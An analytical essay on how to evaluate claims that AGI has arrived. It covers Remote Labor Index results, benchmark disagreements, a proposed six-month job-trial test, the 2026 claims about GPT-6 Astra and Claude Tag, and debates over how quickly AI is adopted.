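Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations in 2025. Some pieces of work had more than one problem.

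| Problem | Share of AI work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client asked for 8 minutes |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | A file in the wrong format |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

In many of these cases, the systems failed to check their work. Anyone who played the 8-second video would have noticed the problem, but the systems were bad at inspecting their own videos, buildings and games. They succeeded mostly at audio, images, written reports and code for interactive charts.

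By July 2026 the failures were less obvious. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different center stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, while the 3D model that the picture should have come from was untextured and misshapen. Work like this is worse for a client than an empty file, because the client might accept it and discover the problem only when the builder opens the model. The automation rate counts each as one failure, so it doesn't measure how severe the errors are.

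An automated judge missed much of this. The Center for AI Safety built one from a leading AI agent and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of the human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8% and they passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated judge may be good enough to tell which of two systems is better, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether either meets a definition of AGI.

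### How much the scaffold matters

The July systems also had a much better setup than those of October. In October, agents typically had an hour and at most $30 to spend per project, and the average attempt cost only $2.34. In July, they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics chip. They ran in Claude Code or Codex, tools that programmers use every day, and could also operate ordinary software by clicking and typing.

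The researchers also added a critic, a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. They say this improved the results, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from the setup. The published figures don't show how much, because they don't include scores with and without the critic. The longer time limit and better software alone probably account for little of the rise, since Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only about 4%.

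Comparisons between the July models have a smaller problem, because Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project and the others had $50. The researchers chose the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token (the unit of text used for pricing) and would have reached a $50 limit on too many projects. This is fair under a definition that allows any price, as long as the price is reported with the result. Someone who cares about cost might compare the models at equal spending and find a smaller gap.

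Under the remote-worker definition, the critic counts as part of the system because the researchers didn't build a separate scaffold for each kind of project.

### Why GPT-5.5 gets 85% on one test and 6% on another

GPT-5.5 has taken three of these tests, with very different results.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the tasks came from | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI | Mostly past freelance projects |
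| Usual result | Documents and spreadsheets | A written answer | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges | Human experts | A language model with a rubric | Trained people |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 38.4% | 6.3% |

Task length probably isn't the main explanation for the difference in scores. GPT-5.5 does much worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Time horizons are based on the assumption that success rates fall with task length, so a horizon measured on software tasks can't predict these results. For example, transcribing music is still too hard for AI even though a skilled person can do it quickly, but a model can finish some digital art in minutes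 that would take a person hours.

The kind of work explains more, because current models are better with text than with video or 3D objects. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index has little of either, partly because its creators excluded content writing on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the actual jobs on Upwork lean more toward software than its list of categories suggests.

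The judges behind the two scores also answer different questions. GDPval judges decide which of two documents is better, while Remote Labor Index judges decide whether a client would accept the work. One missing video is enough to fail a Remote Labor Index project that has ten good files.

So 15.8% probably underestimates the share of self-contained freelance projects that Fable 5 could do, since the projects AI does best are underrepresented. It overestimates the share of remote jobs that Fable 5 could do, because a job includes much more than self-contained projects. GDPval's 84.9% is an even worse estimate of the share of remote jobs, as its tasks are usually only a day's work with the background supplied.

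### A pass rate is not reliability

Like any average success rate, the automation rate doesn't show whether a system always fails on certain projects or sometimes fails on all of them. A rate of 90% could come from a system that always succeeds on 216 of the 240 projects and always fails on the other 24, or from one with a 90% chance of success on each project. A client who ordered ten logos from the second system would have a 35% chance of getting ten good ones.

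To distinguish them, testers have to repeat the same projects, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their five attempts per task. A human evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, so three judges need a combined total of about 137 hours to assess one attempt at every project, and five attempts would take 684 hours. At Fable 5's limit of $150 per project, running the system five times on every project could cost up to $180,000.

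Parity with people doesn't require a score of 100%, either. The index compares each AI's work with that of the freelancer who originally did the project, and a second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes produce worse work and fail. Testers could find a fair target by paying other professionals to do the same projects and judging their work in the same way.

### What a perfect score would leave out

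A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would still not show that a system is feature-complete. The index was designed to use projects that one worker could finish alone and that judges could assess on the spot, so it leaves out much of what makes a job different from a project. It also covers the abilities on the checklist unevenly.

| Ability | How the Remote Labor Index covers it |
| --- | --- |
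| Text, images, audio and video | Thoroughly |
| Computer use | Partly, because the system never works in a client's live services |
| Calls and meetings | Not at all, because projects can't require contact with the client |
| Memory over months | Not at all, because open-ended jobs are excluded |
| Learning on the job | Hardly, because the projects are separate |
| Colleagues and clients | Not at all, because projects can't require a team |
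| Asking for help | Not at all, because the 2025 instructions told systems not to ask questions |

These rules exclude fields such as customer service, recruiting, project management and coaching. They also remove part of the work in the remaining fields, such as working out what the client wants. In the original job, the freelancer may have spent the first two days finding out what the client meant by "modern". For the test, the freelancer supplied the brief, and the researchers made sure that nothing was missing from it.

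Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a perfect score could still be worse than people at kinds of work the test leaves out. They also argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, and not merely fitted to the test, would probably be general enough to take over new jobs too. That is plausible, but the argument applies to an AI that can automate all remote work, not to one that can only complete the selected projects.

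Brand and Burnham expect systems that score high on all three tests to change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. Their conclusion seems right for tests like these. Someone who disagrees could try to disprove it by giving a high-scoring system an actual job.

### A trial period in a real job

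Trial employment tests a system on whole jobs, including the parts nobody wrote down. To test the remote-worker definition, the trials must also cover many different jobs, because success at one, such as bookkeeping, doesn't show that the system can do the others.

The working definition requires the system to be able to do at least 90% of the listed remote jobs. Suppose testers draw 61 job types at random from the list. If the system fails no more than two, they can be 95% confident that it could do at least 90% of the types. With only 29 job types, it would have to pass every one. The definition also requires that the jobs the system can do account for at least 90% of the workers, so a second sample should make larger occupations more likely to be picked. If customer service comes up four times, each trial should be at a different firm. Testers would add the few jobs newer than the list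 to these samples.

Each employer takes on the system and two people who already do that job for a living. All three get the same instructions, documents and logins. The employer divides incoming work among them at random, or divides clients instead in jobs where relationships matter, so a manager can't give the system only the easy cases. The developer can't change the model or scaffold during the trial, but the system may keep notes and learn as it normally would.

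Six months is a sensible length for the trial. It matches Patel's standard for learning on the job and includes two quarter-ends, so a bookkeeper has to remember at the second what the owner decided at the first. But AI changes quickly, and the developer might replace the system before the trial ends. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. A three-month trial would finish sooner but reveal much less about memory.

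The system should get as much supervision as each person in the trial. A human bookkeeper who needs 20 hours of help in the first four weeks and two hours a week after that uses 64 hours in 26 weeks, so the system also gets 64 hours. Those hours have to cover answering questions, correcting mistakes and any engineering done for that one firm.

People in the same profession should grade the work instead of the manager, who knows who did it. They should see no names or other identifying clues, and should open the original files as well as the finished pictures or reports. Three judges per item would reduce the effect of personal taste. Calls are hard to grade blind if the system's voice is recognizable, so judges could read transcripts, although these hide awkward pauses and interruptions. Some mistakes appear only later, such as when a tax office rejects a return, so the final grading should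 wait a few months.

The system passes a job if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does every core duty without handing any back.
- It stays within the supervision budget.
- Judges rate its ordinary work at least as highly, on average, as that of the two people.
- It makes each kind of serious error no more often than competent people do.

The last condition is hard to check in a single trial. If competent bookkeepers get one payment in 1,000 wrong, as in the earlier example, testers would need to see about 3,000 payments without an error to be 95% confident that the system is at least that reliable. A small firm might make only a few hundred payments in six months. Testers can combine results from several firms and plant test cases in a copy of the accounts where no money moves. One test case could be an email, apparently from a supplier, asking the firm to send payments to a new bank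 account.

The pass mark for each job must also be one that competent people nearly always reach. If competent people in every job failed one trial in ten because of bad luck or a difficult manager, a system exactly as good as they are would have only a 5% chance of passing the 61-job test. Testers should try the grading on people and adjust it before testing any system.

Paying two people for half a year in each of 61 trials would cost about $4.3 million at an annual wage of $70,000. A second sample would double that, and judging would add to the cost. A large AI company could easily afford it. Finding over a hundred employers willing to give an unproven system access to their clients and accounts would be harder. Because a third failure ends the test, testers can begin with the jobs in the sample that depend most on live calls and long memory.

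## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips OpenAI used to train the model. He had declared AGI twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

Jensen Huang made one such claim on a podcast in March, where he defined AGI as AI that can create a company worth $1 billion. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. In August, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026), he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That sounds more like narrow AI. His September post didn't define AGI.

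Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't make him wrong. Marcus also has a stake, a bet against AI progress that runs to the end of 2027.

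Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful than Huang. At the press briefing for Astra, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI is now a marketing term. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman more kindly, as making a historical claim. On this reading, people might one day say that Astra began the AGI era, just as the first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones.

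AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and links to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. That sentence isn't in the interview transcript, where Brockman says that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold." He may have made the stronger claim elsewhere, but his statement in the interview could be true even if Astra isn't AGI.

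Two months earlier, the writer Daniel Miessler made the most specific claim, about Anthropic's Claude Tag. This product puts the Claude model into Slack, the workplace chat program, where anyone in a channel can give it work. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) defines AGI as "an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker" and says he is 85% sure that Claude Tag meets this definition.

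### Four steps for checking a claim

The same procedure works for all three claims:

1. Find the speaker's definition, preferably one written down before the system came out.
2. Name the system. It can be one model, a model with its scaffold, or several models that work together, but all the evidence has to come from that system.
3. Match the evidence to each clause of the definition.
4. List the clauses that nobody has tested.

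Huang's September claim fails at the first step. It doesn't meet his March definition either, because nobody has shown Astra building a billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that until someone does, "it's a hypothetical." Building such a company is also a poor test of generality, since an AI could do it with one lucky app and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

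Brockman came closer to defining AGI in a podcast from the spring than in his September remarks. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* summarizes the podcast, in which he predicted AGI within a couple of years and described it as uneven AI that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This resembles the remote-worker definition, except that it counts tasks instead of whole jobs. Astra falls well short of this description, with a score of 41.4% on the office tasks in AutomationBench.

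Miessler's claim passes the first two steps. He had published a similar definition in March and predicted that a product meeting it would appear in 2026 or 2027 and be onboarded like a new employee. Like the remote-worker definition, his counts the product and not just the model. But his definition is still ambiguous, because "an average knowledge worker" could mean a single worker in an easy job or workers in nearly every kind of office job.

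Miessler's evidence is much weaker. He read the documentation and watched an Anthropic webinar, but didn't report a trial. His main example is an imaginary coordinator called Chris, who has been at a company for 13 years. A manager tells Claude to read all of Chris's emails, documents, Slack messages and meeting transcripts, work out what Chris does, and schedule tasks to do it better. In the story, this takes 37 minutes.

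The documentation supports part of the definition by showing that Claude Tag can take requests from colleagues, reproduce a software bug, and post a weekly sales summary. It doesn't show that the system can replace anyone. The webinar tells customers to brief Claude like a capable new hire and then "verify the result," but Miessler gives no figures for how often the result is wrong or how long the checking takes. A trial alongside a real coordinator would provide those figures.

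The second step catches mistakes on both sides. Shortly after Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but Astra should not be credited with finding it.

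A sceptical example in Roytburg's article has the same problem. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Needing that much supervision would be a serious weakness in a remote worker, but Halperin used GPT-5.6, an older model, so his experience is little evidence about Astra.

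### One system, several definitions

Astra is a useful test case because it has some of the best published scores, yet the verdict on it varies widely with the definition of AGI used.

Under the remote-worker definition, nobody has shown that Astra is AGI. It scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but hardly any remote jobs need that ability. Its results on office work are much lower, and nobody has published figures for live calls, months of work with one client, or how often it succeeds when it repeats the same job. Given its AutomationBench score, Astra is also unlikely to be able to do 90% of remote jobs today.

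Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold with two scales, one for how many tasks a system can do and one for how well it does them. According to Todd, a system is "competent AGI" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as planning and judging its own work. The paper's 2025 update put the AI of the time one level below competent, at "emerging AGI."

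Astra is at least at that lower level. Whether it is "competent" depends on which tasks the wide range includes. If most of them are mathematics, coding and science questions, Astra probably passes easily. If they include running a project for several weeks, there isn't enough evidence to say. The two scales describe an uneven system better than a yes or no would, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

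### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. The system enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without written instructions. It has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions. According to Forrester, leading models scored about 1% six months before Astra.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, measured Astra's score at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page leads with the higher score.

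The standard software treats every company's models alike, so 62.7% is the fairer number for comparing them. But 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do, because the adapter contains no help with particular games and an employer could use it for other work. The 37-point gap shows how much a system can lose when it has to restart its reasoning at every step.

ARC Prize itself warns that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI. The test covers learning within a session, and Forrester notes that what Astra learned disappeared when the run ended. The test also measures efficiency by counting the moves in a game, which leaves out everything the model read beforehand. Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI early on, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet first.

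### The psychometric definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the test gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities.

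| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One memory task is to recall the name of someone the system met yesterday, and one speed task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The framework specifies tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a new model, though two graders may disagree. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% figure is not a score for Astra.

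The total can also hide a crucial weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of a plain average. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero.

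Researchers disagree about whether notes and long inputs can stand in for long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a huge working memory in place of long-term memory, or looks facts up because it can't recall them reliably. They argue that these workarounds are expensive to run and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that written notes have gone "unreasonably far."

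For a remote worker, Brockman is right that the method doesn't matter, as long as the notes still work after several months.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition of AGI, partly because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They are also interested in the abilities of a single educated person, not the combined know-how of a whole economy. They don't present their score as a prediction of automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

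The iPhone example doesn't affect the remote-worker definition, because an iPhone can't do anyone's job. The point about know-how does affect it, because a well-educated adult can't prepare a corporate tax return without training. A system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do most of the jobs on a list. Conversely, a deaf bookkeeper would lose most of the points for hearing but could still be excellent at the job.

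### The ten tasks and Forrester's verdict

Marcus made a bet at 10:1 odds with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is much more optimistic about AI progress than Marcus. They agreed on ten tasks, including laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. If an AI could do eight of the ten, that would be strong evidence of generality.

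*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an anonymous news digest, reports that Marcus credits Astra with only one or two tasks. This is thin evidence because the digest doesn't specify which tasks or how he judged them. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is encouraging for the video game task, although a commercial game can be far longer and more complicated than the benchmark's games.

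Forrester, a research and advisory firm, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. It has a point about the screenplay, since very few educated adults could write one that good. Allowing two failures helps only if no more than two tasks are that hard. Forrester also accuses Marcus, a coauthor of the psychometric paper, of moving from that definition to the ten tasks, but the bet is older than the paper. A fairer criticism is that Marcus has endorsed two standards and answered Huang with the one that includes tasks far beyond an ordinary adult's ability.

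Forrester reaches the opposite verdict from Marcus. In August 2025, it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It described four stages and expected the first, "competent," between 2026 and 2030. Now it says that stage has arrived:

- Tool-building: Astra wrote its own Python libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3.
- Learning: Astra improved during a session, which Forrester considers just enough.
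- Collaboration: models can clarify a goal in conversation, but unreliably, and they don't adapt to a colleague over months.

This verdict carries more weight than Huang's because Forrester published its criteria 13 months earlier. But Forrester's first stage of AGI requires effective work only "within a specific domain under close supervision," while its overall definition requires work across domains, so a system could reach the first stage without being general. The first stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester offers no evidence that Astra does this. Forrester's standard for "competent" is much weaker than DeepMind's, which requires a system to match the median skilled person.

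*AGI is Here*, an essay from February 2026, uses the most generous criteria. It lists what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018: thinking, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. It calls Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 "minimum viable AGI" on that basis. Astra would qualify too, but the criteria require only a meaningful attempt at most tasks, and running a payroll correctly is much harder than attempting it.

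| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra |
| --- | --- |
| Remote worker | Not shown, and unlikely given its office-work scores |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least "emerging"; "competent" depends on the tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Nearly perfect with the adapter, but not a test for AGI as a whole |
| Psychometric definition | No published score |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | One or two of ten, by Marcus's reported count |
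| Forrester's first stage | Met, according to Forrester |
| *AGI is Here* | Met |

The AGI Society makes a broader comparison, using tests that go back to Turing and include Nilsson's employment test. It says that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted and that several of the proposed abilities haven't been tested on Astra directly. For Turing's conversation test, its table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Assuming that Astra does at least as well as those models may be safe for conversation, where newer models are rarely worse, but it would be a bad assumption for reliability.

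### Which of Todd's objections still hold

In early 2026, when people were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI, Todd argued that neither met any of the most prominent definitions. AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others, which made it "jagged." Some of his examples quickly became outdated, but his argument didn't depend on any single failure.

| Weakness Todd listed | Position by late 2026 |
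| --- | --- |
| Novel research | Overtaken in mathematics, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows |
| Simple web navigation | Much improved, though Astra's main computer-use score comes from tasks without internet access |
| Playing Pokémon | Weaker as an objection, since Astra can learn unfamiliar games |
| Learning over more than about a week | Partly overtaken through notes; months remain untested |
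| Managing a project for more than a couple of days | Still open for loosely specified work |
| Dealing with people who try to cheat it | No published result for Astra in a long-running job |

The first row is about AI in general, because Astra didn't find the proof. Todd also mentioned flying a drone and making a sandwich, which the remote-worker definition leaves out.

Todd's argument that a system without the right scaffold wasn't AGI yet holds up well. Some people said the models were already intelligent enough and only lacked the scaffold, and he replied that building it was a large part of the challenge. Miessler's essay fits this view closely. He says that skilled users of Claude Code could already have automated someone like Chris with weeks or months of preparation, and that Claude Tag matters because it removes that work. If he is right about the product, the system gained an ability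 in July even though the model was the same.

### Whether critics have moved the goalposts

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts for AGI toward superintelligence "instead of just calling it." The accusation has some historical support. Musser describes how people redrew the boundary between human and machine after computers won at chess and Go, and again when chatbots arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

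Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. He thinks the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived because models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, requiring professional quality adds a condition that isn't part of the meaning of "general".

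But several early definitions did contain it, and no system has met them in full. The 1997 definition, Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter are all stricter than what Agüera y Arcas describes, and they predate the models he was describing.

People have mostly changed the tests, such as chess. Dropping a test is reasonable when it turns out to measure something narrower than expected, but less reasonable when the only reason is that a machine has passed it. Readers can tell whether a particular critic has done the latter by checking what that critic wrote earlier. The same check applies to people announcing AGI. Huang also moved the goalposts when he went from using a billion-dollar company as the standard in March to giving no definition in September.

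Some of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from being closer to it. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, one commenter compares AGI to a house. From across the city, the house is effectively a point, so "Which way is my house?" has a simple answer. From the yard or the hallway, the question stops making sense. Similarly, a vague idea can look precise from a distance and vaguer up close, without anyone being dishonest. Another commenter borrows Toby Ord's analogy of hikers climbing into a cloud. The hikers can't say exactly when they entered it, but they only need to know when to rope themselves together.

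This argument is persuasive about the word "AGI," and it explains why sensible people can disagree about Astra. It is less persuasive about a definition with a list of jobs and a 90% threshold. People would argue about borderline jobs, perhaps for months, if a system were close to that threshold. But a system that could do only half of the listed jobs would clearly fall short, even if it felt like AGI to its users.

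Announcing AGI too early can also backfire. The essay's announcement was meant to wake people up to the risks, but a commenter feared that people would try the models, feel underwhelmed, and ignore the next warning. Todd similarly argues that if AGI is already here and life looks much the same, people may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. People can also warn about the risks without claiming that AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

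## Deciding whether slow adoption means missing ability

How much slow adoption counts against AI's ability depends on how quickly firms would take up a system that could do the work. People who doubt an announcement of AGI often argue that if AI could do remote jobs, firms would already be using it for them, since a capable AI should cost less than a person and be easier to hire. Very few firms have given whole jobs to AI, so the doubters conclude that it lacks the ability. The standard reply is that new technologies take years to spread.

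### Patel's case that diffusion is an excuse

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks people use it to avoid admitting that the models lack abilities most jobs need. He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join the economy immediately. Byrnes says AGI will be able to do whatever those immigrants do.

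Patel adds that an AI should be easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's Slack messages and shared files in minutes, and absorb the skills of the firm's other AI workers. Hiring people is also something like a lemons market, because employers can't tell good workers from bad before they pay them, but a firm that had vetted one AI model could start another copy. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel doesn't believe that smaller ones are keeping them from hiring AI.

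Patel's main evidence is AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he expects that firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. He says AI companies' revenue is too low by four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. That probably overstates the gap a little, though it is still enormous. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel's interview show, that Anthropic's revenue reached $9–10 billion in 2025, and the $50 trillion that Patel gives for all human wages is about 5,000 times that.

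But revenue can be low because AI is cheap. If an AI did a $50,000-a-year bookkeeping job for $500 a year, its developer's revenue would rise by only 1% of the wages replaced. A chip shortage could also keep firms from buying as much AI work as they want. The amount of work firms have handed over to AI is better evidence than what they pay for it, and that amount was also small when Patel wrote.

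Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job, and he adds an argument about cost. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do that, but if each laboratory's slides need their own training program, automating the job may cost more than it saves.

### What the comparison with a new hire leaves out

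Immigrants don't always join the economy immediately. A surgeon who moves abroad may have to spend years requalifying before she is allowed to operate, although she already had the skill when she arrived. Byrnes's comparison with immigrants therefore includes cases where rules keep able people out of work, and it is more convincing for jobs that don't need a license.

Immigrants also take jobs that firms already know how to fill, using a standard contract, a payroll system, insurance and a routine for giving new staff their logins. A firm has none of these for its first AI worker, and someone has to decide which files the AI may see and who is responsible for its mistakes. But the firm has to work most of this out only once, so the hundredth AI worker should be much easier to take on than the first. Onboarding can therefore explain why a firm hasn't started using AI, but it doesn't explain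 well why a firm that has used AI for two years still gives it only parts of jobs.

Vetting a model is harder than Patel suggests. GPT-5.5 scores 85% on GDPval and 6% on the Remote Labor Index, which would leave an employer unsure which test resembles the job. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the employer can't assume the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. But firms can share what they learn about a model much more easily than what they learn about a job applicant, because they are all considering the same model.

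Liability is the best reason for an employer to refuse a capable AI. An accountant who files a fraudulent return can lose her license or go to prison, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives her clients someone to hold responsible. An AI has no license to lose, and unless its developer agrees to cover the losses it causes, the employer bears all of them. An employer could therefore reasonably turn down an AI that makes fewer mistakes than a human accountant, but the AI would still have the ability under the remote-worker definition.

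These objections matter less for work such as writing product descriptions, where mistakes do little harm, the client can judge the result in a minute, and no law requires a human to do the work. Slow adoption there is much better evidence of missing ability than slow adoption in tax or medicine.

### The case that adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think AI will spread slowly however good the models become. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion proved that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had immediate effects on the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such clear moment of success and no such immediate effects. If a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing to act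 on, because people would still have to build useful products, train workers, reorganize firms and change laws.

Narayanan's 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), divides the process into four stages. The first corresponds to the capability stage in RAND's framework.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software |
| --- | --- | --- |
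| Methods and capabilities | Models improve | Models write better code |
| Products | Companies make the ability usable | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Users find out what works | Developers replace casual "vibe coding" with more careful methods |
| Adaptation | Firms and industries reorganize | Perhaps companies write their own software instead of buying it |

Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

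Narayanan's main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and gears and belts carried its power to every machine. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which he says did not work. Electrification worked once owners used electricity's ability to go wherever a machine needs it to arrange the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labor laws and new ways of hiring and training workers.

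Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that would undermine the remote-worker definition. They say that outperforming humans at most valuable work is a property of the world, not of an AI system, so testing for it in a laboratory is a "category error". For example, they argue that society shouldn't let AI run large experiments on people, and without that permission no system can do a medical researcher's job, whatever its abilities. They add that we won't know whether AI could automate real work until AI has spread everywhere.

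The remote-worker definition uses the word "could", so lacking permission to do a job wouldn't count against the system. A laboratory can't reproduce the mess of a real job, but a tester can learn a lot without deploying AI everywhere. Trying the system in 61 randomly chosen jobs would give good evidence about thousands of others.

The disagreement between Narayanan and Patel depends largely on definitions. Narayanan lists four barriers to adoption: reliability, connecting AI to a firm's existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. Only regulation is clearly separate from ability. Reliability is part of the remote-worker definition, and Narayanan says it is the concern firms cite most. The other two are missing abilities if a human contractor with the same onboarding could handle them. Narayanan may therefore be right that today's models will transform the economy over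 a couple of decades even if they don't improve, and Patel may also be right that they aren't AGI.

Narayanan also warns against assuming that firms are simply slow, because the people who deploy AI without much success may know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't. That supports Patel's inference, although the two reach very different conclusions about how fast a better system would spread.

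### Whether electricity is a good comparison

Electrifying a factory properly meant moving heavy machines and sometimes putting up a new building. Remote workers already do their jobs through software, and nobody needs to rebuild that software for an AI that can use the same screens. A developer can also release a new model to millions of users in a day, which no maker of electric motors could do.

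A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else could save part of the power bill, but the workers, machines and products stayed the same. Replacing a remote worker would save a firm most of a salary, so the firm would have a good reason to adopt a true drop-in worker even without reorganizing anything.

As *My AI Opinions* argues, AGI could do much of the technical work of installing itself. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factories they were installed in, it might also suggest how to reorganize the firm. The owner would still have to agree, and regulators and trade unions might have to as well.

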